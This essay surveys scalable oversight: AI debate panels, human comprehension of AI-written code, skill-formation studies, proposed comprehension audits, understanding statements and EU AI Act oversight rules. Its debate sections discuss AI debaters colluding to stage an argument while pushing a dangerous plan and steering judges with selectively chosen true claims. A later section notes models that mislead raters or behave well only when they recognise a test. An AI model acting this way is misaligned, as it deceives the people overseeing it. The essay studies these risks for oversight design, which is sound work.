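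More judges can help if they make different mistakes. If seven people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 71% of the time. If the same tricks fool all seven, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Carro and colleagues saw a similar pattern with AI judges. Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. It didn't help panels of seven copies of the same model, where minorities with the right answer switched more often than minorities with the wrong answer.

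The two debaters might also cooperate. They are often copies of one model, as they were in both Carro's and Kenton's studies. The usual reply is that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so either could win by exposing a secret agreement. This reply works if the debaters care mainly about winning. But if both want people to adopt the same dangerous plan, either might accept losing the debate, and the judge would see a lively argument about details that don't matter. Using systems from different developers would make cooperation less likely, though those systems may have learned similar habits from similar data.

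*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two AI advisers cooperate openly to reduce a disagreement to simple points that a much weaker judge can check. This avoids rewarding rhetoric, but it gives the judge less protection if both advisers are deceptive.

Arguments about many questions don't end in a step that a judge can check. Two systems could argue about whether the public will put up with a month of power cuts while engineers install a new grid, and end at a forecast or value judgment that the judge can't verify. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident for reasons they can't break into steps that a layperson could verify. Irving and colleagues argue that a debater should be able to win by admitting that a question is too hard and defending that answer. This would be very useful to a panel if the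 judge can tell when a question is too hard and when a debater would just rather avoid it.

### A right verdict without understanding

In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Samuel Bowman hoped that debate would leave a person fully understanding why the answer is correct, but the theory guarantees much less. In the million-step example, the judge learns whether one step is right and sees almost nothing of the other 999,999. If the starting conditions changed, the judge could not predict the result.

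Irving and colleagues give a more extreme example. Two systems debate a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, and narrow their disagreement to a single inference. The judge might see that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing what the words in them mean. With the help of an opponent that had every reason to find the first mistake, the judge would have verified something but would understand no more of the mathematics than before. Irving and colleagues admit that this will leave readers uneasy, and ask whether such a judge could miss a hidden flaw.

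A judge can also reach the right verdict and come away misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that there are usually many honest ways to win a debate, and a system can choose among them for its own purposes. Suppose a panel must decide whether a grid plan stays within its budget, and it does. The winning system could support this with true examples that make one supplier look good, and the panel might later choose that supplier without knowing why it seemed the obvious choice. In their mathematical model, each round can carry only a small hint, but the hints can add up in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for a consistent slant across several rounds, which makes such steering harder but not impossible.

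Carro and colleagues looked for signs that people had learned more from a debate than whether its claim was true. They had some participants read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about another on the same subject. For instance, someone might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then say whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who were asked about the claim they had read about. However, there were too few participants in this group to rule out guessing.

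## Testing whether the people in charge understand

A judge can reach the right verdict in a debate and still not understand the subject. If a company or regulator wants the people in charge of an AI system to understand it, someone has to check whether they do. Asking them is the easiest way, but it is unreliable because people tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

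1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

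People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after writing explanations of how they work. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) also reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. Self-ratings are therefore least reliable for knowledge of how things work, which is the kind an overseer needs most.

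People may confuse knowing how to use a technology with understanding how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which buttons to press, and don't care about short-range radio. Someone who runs AI agents all day might feel that they understand the agents' work when they are only good at giving instructions. Having an AI system to ask could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up.

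Attempting an explanation doesn't always dispel the illusion. Lawson's non-experts were almost as confident after the bicycle-drawing task as before it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) found that explaining something unrelated can also lower people's ratings of their own understanding, so a lower rating may reflect a general loss of confidence. Someone else has to check the explanation to find a particular gap.

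### More code than anyone has time to read

Even people who could understand an AI system's work may not have time to read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work, possibly without understanding it.

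Some staff say this is already happening. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These remarks come from only three people, and Bodkin and colleagues presumably chose them because they were striking.

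The study also examined 2,135 open-source software projects from organisations that work on AI. Programmers on these projects submit each change for a colleague to review before merging it into the main code. The study compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

| Type of merged change | Reviewed by another person, March 2024 → June 2026 | Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, March 2024 → June 2026 |
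|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 78% → 79% | 3.9 → 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | None detected → 71% | None detected → 1.4 |
| From accounts that merge very large numbers of changes | 48% → 20% | 1.4 → 0.8 |

The comment rates cover only changes that a person reviewed. They fell both because reviewers wrote fewer comments and because changes got longer. Among changes with no detected AI use, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, so most of the decline comes from the extra length. The fall from 48% to 20% also looks worse than it is, because many projects joined the sample later. In projects active throughout, the share fell from 49% to 44%.

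These numbers show how much there is to read, but they don't measure understanding, because a reviewer who understands everything may have nothing to say. The median regular contributor submitted about 6,300 lines in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. At a minute a line, a colleague would need 104 hours to read the first amount and 295 hours, more than half of a quarter's working time, to read the second. Some of those lines are deletions or come from automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely.

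Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents, 12 of them at a single company, and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. This shortcut often misled the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. When an agent repeatedly stops to ask for permission, users who keep approving its requests may stop paying attention to what they are approving, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls "approval fatigue".

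### What people learn when AI does the task

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help affects how well programmers understand what they have just built. They recruited 52 people who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, including a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran.

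The researchers randomly gave half of the participants an AI chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, about 15% of the total (the paper gives 17%). If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

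The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, a skill people need when AI-written code fails. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant:

| What participants did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
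| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups in the first and last rows both let the AI write the code, but the two people who then asked about it took four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. Two people are hardly any evidence, and participants chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may have asked more questions. This would be easy to test by assigning people to each approach at random.

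An hour with an unfamiliar library can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates in which those who relied more on AI learned less, though weaker students may also rely on it more. Groups can also fail to understand what they build. Willison, a programmer and blogger, passes on a story about a student team that after seven or eight weeks could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The team blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together.

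Other developers say AI has taught them things. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. They may well have learned a lot, but a survey can't measure how much because, like Rozenblit and Keil's first ratings, it relies on people's own judgment of what they understand.

### An oral examination for AI researchers

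Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies examine their researchers much as a university examines a doctoral student. They call this a comprehension audit, and it works like this:

1. Independent auditors work inside the company for months and follow its code, experiments and planned releases.
2. They select a contribution, such as a change to how the company trains its models. They might choose it because it is important, because nobody seems to have reviewed it, or at random.
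3. They study the contribution before telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why its makers designed it that way and how it can fail. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure.
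6. After a failure, the company pauses the release of everything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that someone has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the pause continues in the meantime.

The required depth varies by topic:

- *Deep understanding* of the design, of how the software behaves, and of the process that led to it.
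- *Familiarity* with the main findings and with how the team analysed its results.
- *Limited understanding* of the AI model's internals and of the root causes of its behaviour. Contributors don't have to know more about these than the rest of the industry does.

No individual has to know everything, but for each important question at least one contributor must be able to answer.

In a fictional example, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and people reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. An auditor asks what happens if a trial stops early, and the lead says the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed trials, so an unfinished trial could rank first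 using scores for tests that were never run. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

The example shows why a live examiner is better than a questionnaire. The lead would have passed if asked only the prepared questions, but a what-if question exposed the gap in their understanding.

The no-AI rule would need enforcing. Shen and Tamkin had to abandon their first recruitment platform because about a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about a quarter still did. An auditor in the room could prevent most of this, but couldn't easily tell whether the contributor had only learned the answer the night before.

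Auditors can't examine every contribution, so the number of audits matters. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If a tenth would fail, 22 audits give a 90% chance. But if only one in 100 would fail, a 90% chance requires about 230 audits, or more than two years of auditing at two a week. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company is losing its understanding in general, but they will probably miss a single dangerous gap.

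These figures also assume that auditors recognise every gap they come across. If they recognise only half, they have a 68% chance of finding any gaps in 22 audits at a failure rate of one in ten.

I think the most serious weakness is that auditors may learn about a contribution from the same AI system that taught the contributors. The proposal lets auditors use AI to prepare, as long as they can justify their own opinions, so both sides could believe the same false explanation and the contributors would pass. One precaution would be to ask for predictions and check them against the artefact. For example, a member of the panel judging a new electricity grid could predict which regions would lose power if a particular substation failed, and the auditor could then simulate the failure. Even an auditor misled by the AI system would see that a wrong prediction was wrong, provided that the simulation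 was sound and didn't come from the same system.

### What researchers don't have to explain

At the lowest tier, staff don't have to explain the part of an AI system that people understand least. Bodkin and colleagues think this is the only fair standard, because no company could pass an audit that required knowledge nobody has. Interpretability researchers can so far explain only fragments of a large model.

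But this means a team could pass and still be badly wrong about its model. Suppose a company rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. The team can explain the reward, the data, every line of the training code and the test results, and still have trained a model that misleads people, as Wen and colleagues did. The team might also not know whether its model behaves well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. An audit of this kind covers how people made the model much more than what the model has learned.

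The standard also depends on what the industry knows. Auditors can ask for more if interpretability improves, but the standard stays low if every company neglects it. A stricter rule could require teams to list what they can't explain about a model and say which safeguards would still work if their best guess were wrong. A team that doesn't know whether its model can recognise tests would then have to explain why its safety case doesn't rely on those tests.

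### Thresholds and legal duties

In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, for anyone responsible for approving an AI system's output. A person above this threshold can find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another.

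The minimum understanding someone needs depends on the job. A programmer needs to know what must stay true for the program to work, but doesn't need to memorise a language's syntax. Lin and colleagues suggest testing programmers by planting a bug and asking them to diagnose it without AI. Doctors could review patient charts with deliberate errors in them. If people can't meet the minimum, the institution can change how they work with the AI system, narrow their role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it.

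Lin and colleagues argue that oversight collapses suddenly below the threshold, but they don't measure that threshold in any profession. They reason that people don't notice their loss of understanding as long as the AI system works, and then something unusual happens and nobody can cope. The discovery would be sudden, but people's understanding could still have declined gradually. If so, regular tests would give useful warning, which is a better reason for testing than a sharp threshold would be.

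*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) is a proposal that focuses on whoever decides to deploy a system. A company traditionally shows that it understands a system by writing a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. AI can now write a coherent safety case, so the document no longer shows that anyone at the company understands the system.

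Barrett and colleagues would therefore have the decision-maker also write a Personal Understanding Statement. It covers the system in its setting, the argument that the system is safe, the decision itself, and why the decision-maker has framed the decision that way. For each of these, the decision-maker must show they can explain it, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. The decision-maker also lists what they don't understand and whether it matters. This comes close to the stricter rule for model internals. Barrett and colleagues have written tests for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but have not tried them on anyone.

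Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and medicine. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice anomalies, and override or stop them. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set August 2026 as the start date for these rules for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as December 2027.

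The article doesn't specify how much the overseer must understand or require anyone to test that understanding. It also wouldn't cover most of the internal research that worries Bodkin and colleagues. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. If overseers can't stop a system, even a perfect understanding of it won't make them much of a safeguard.

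### Cost, competition and mistakes people understand

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. A large AI company could easily manage that, but keeping up with what its AI systems write would take its staff more time than the audits. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it.

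A company that accepts this bottleneck could lose to one that doesn't. Bodkin and colleagues reply that governments could require audits of every company, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have already committed to giving outside evaluators deep access. But those commitments don't include testing what staff understand, and one country's rules wouldn't bind competitors in other countries. The reply works best if understanding also saves time, for instance because a team that knows its own code can repair it quickly, but nobody has measured whether it saves enough to offset the bottleneck.

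People can also understand something and still make a serious mistake. In a second fictional example, an engineer reruns a test after getting an odd result, uses the second result, and admits that they can't justify leaving out the first. The result of the audit is still a pass, because the engineer can explain what they did and what might have caused the odd result. Bodkin and colleagues call this an error of judgment and would address it through recommendations. They want a failure to mean only that people have lost their understanding, and they don't want to give teams a reason to hide mistakes.

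That is a sensible way to design a test, but it means a pass isn't evidence that the work is good. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, and part of what they had learned led them to cut back the water. If an AI reviewer caught more errors than people who understood the code, a company might reasonably prefer to pay for the AI reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate without people. I agree for now, mostly because someone still has to decide what the reviewer should look for, and an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the system that wrote the code.

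There is some evidence that audits could help even teams that auditors never visit. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But the proposal forbids punishing individuals, so that companies can't blame junior staff for systems they couldn't control. Any pressure would therefore have to come from the threat of a paused release, which managers would probably feel more than programmers.

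### Keeping people who are able to understand

A test can show that people no longer understand their systems, but it can't provide people who do. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents. More reliable agents wouldn't necessarily help, since people would get even less practice dealing with failures.

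Employers could build some practice into the work. Lin and colleagues suggest that people write down their assumptions before they see an AI system's answer, and occasionally do a task without the system. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people out of supervisory work before their attention fades. These measures would slow people down and can easily become a formality, so employers would need to try them only on important or unusual work and check whether scores on unaided tests improved.

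They also assume there are experts whose skills need maintaining. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* points out that programmers gain senior skills by doing junior jobs, which are the easiest to automate. A junior programmer who learned too little in 2025 wouldn't normally take on senior work until 2030–2035, so employers may not notice the shortage of skilled senior programmers for years, and would then need years more to fix it.

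Park makes the same argument about mathematics. He writes that a proof is a product, while understanding is a capacity that exists only in trained people, so a library of every theorem won't help if nobody can read them. He doesn't think recorded lectures or AI tutors can replace years of work under people who already have the skill, just as nobody would attempt open-heart surgery after watching videos. The nine mathematicians who simplified OpenAI's unit distance proof could do so because universities had trained them long before anyone needed them to do it.

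Park's evidence that the United States is losing this capacity is mostly about money. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half. Federal budget disputes explain much of this, so it isn't good evidence that AI is making people less able to understand mathematics. He also dismisses AI tutors too quickly, since some of Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have learned well by asking an AI system questions. But a tutor can't help students who never enrol, and fewer people will spend years learning to check AI systems' work if nobody will pay them to do it.

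Park wants the government to fund doctoral training and permanent posts, and to set up public institutions whose experts can examine AI systems without depending on the companies that make them. There is a precedent in mathematics, where a National Research Council committee warned in 1984 that federal support had eroded. Funding rose substantially over the next few years but never reached the committee's targets, and within a decade the government's commitment had faded.
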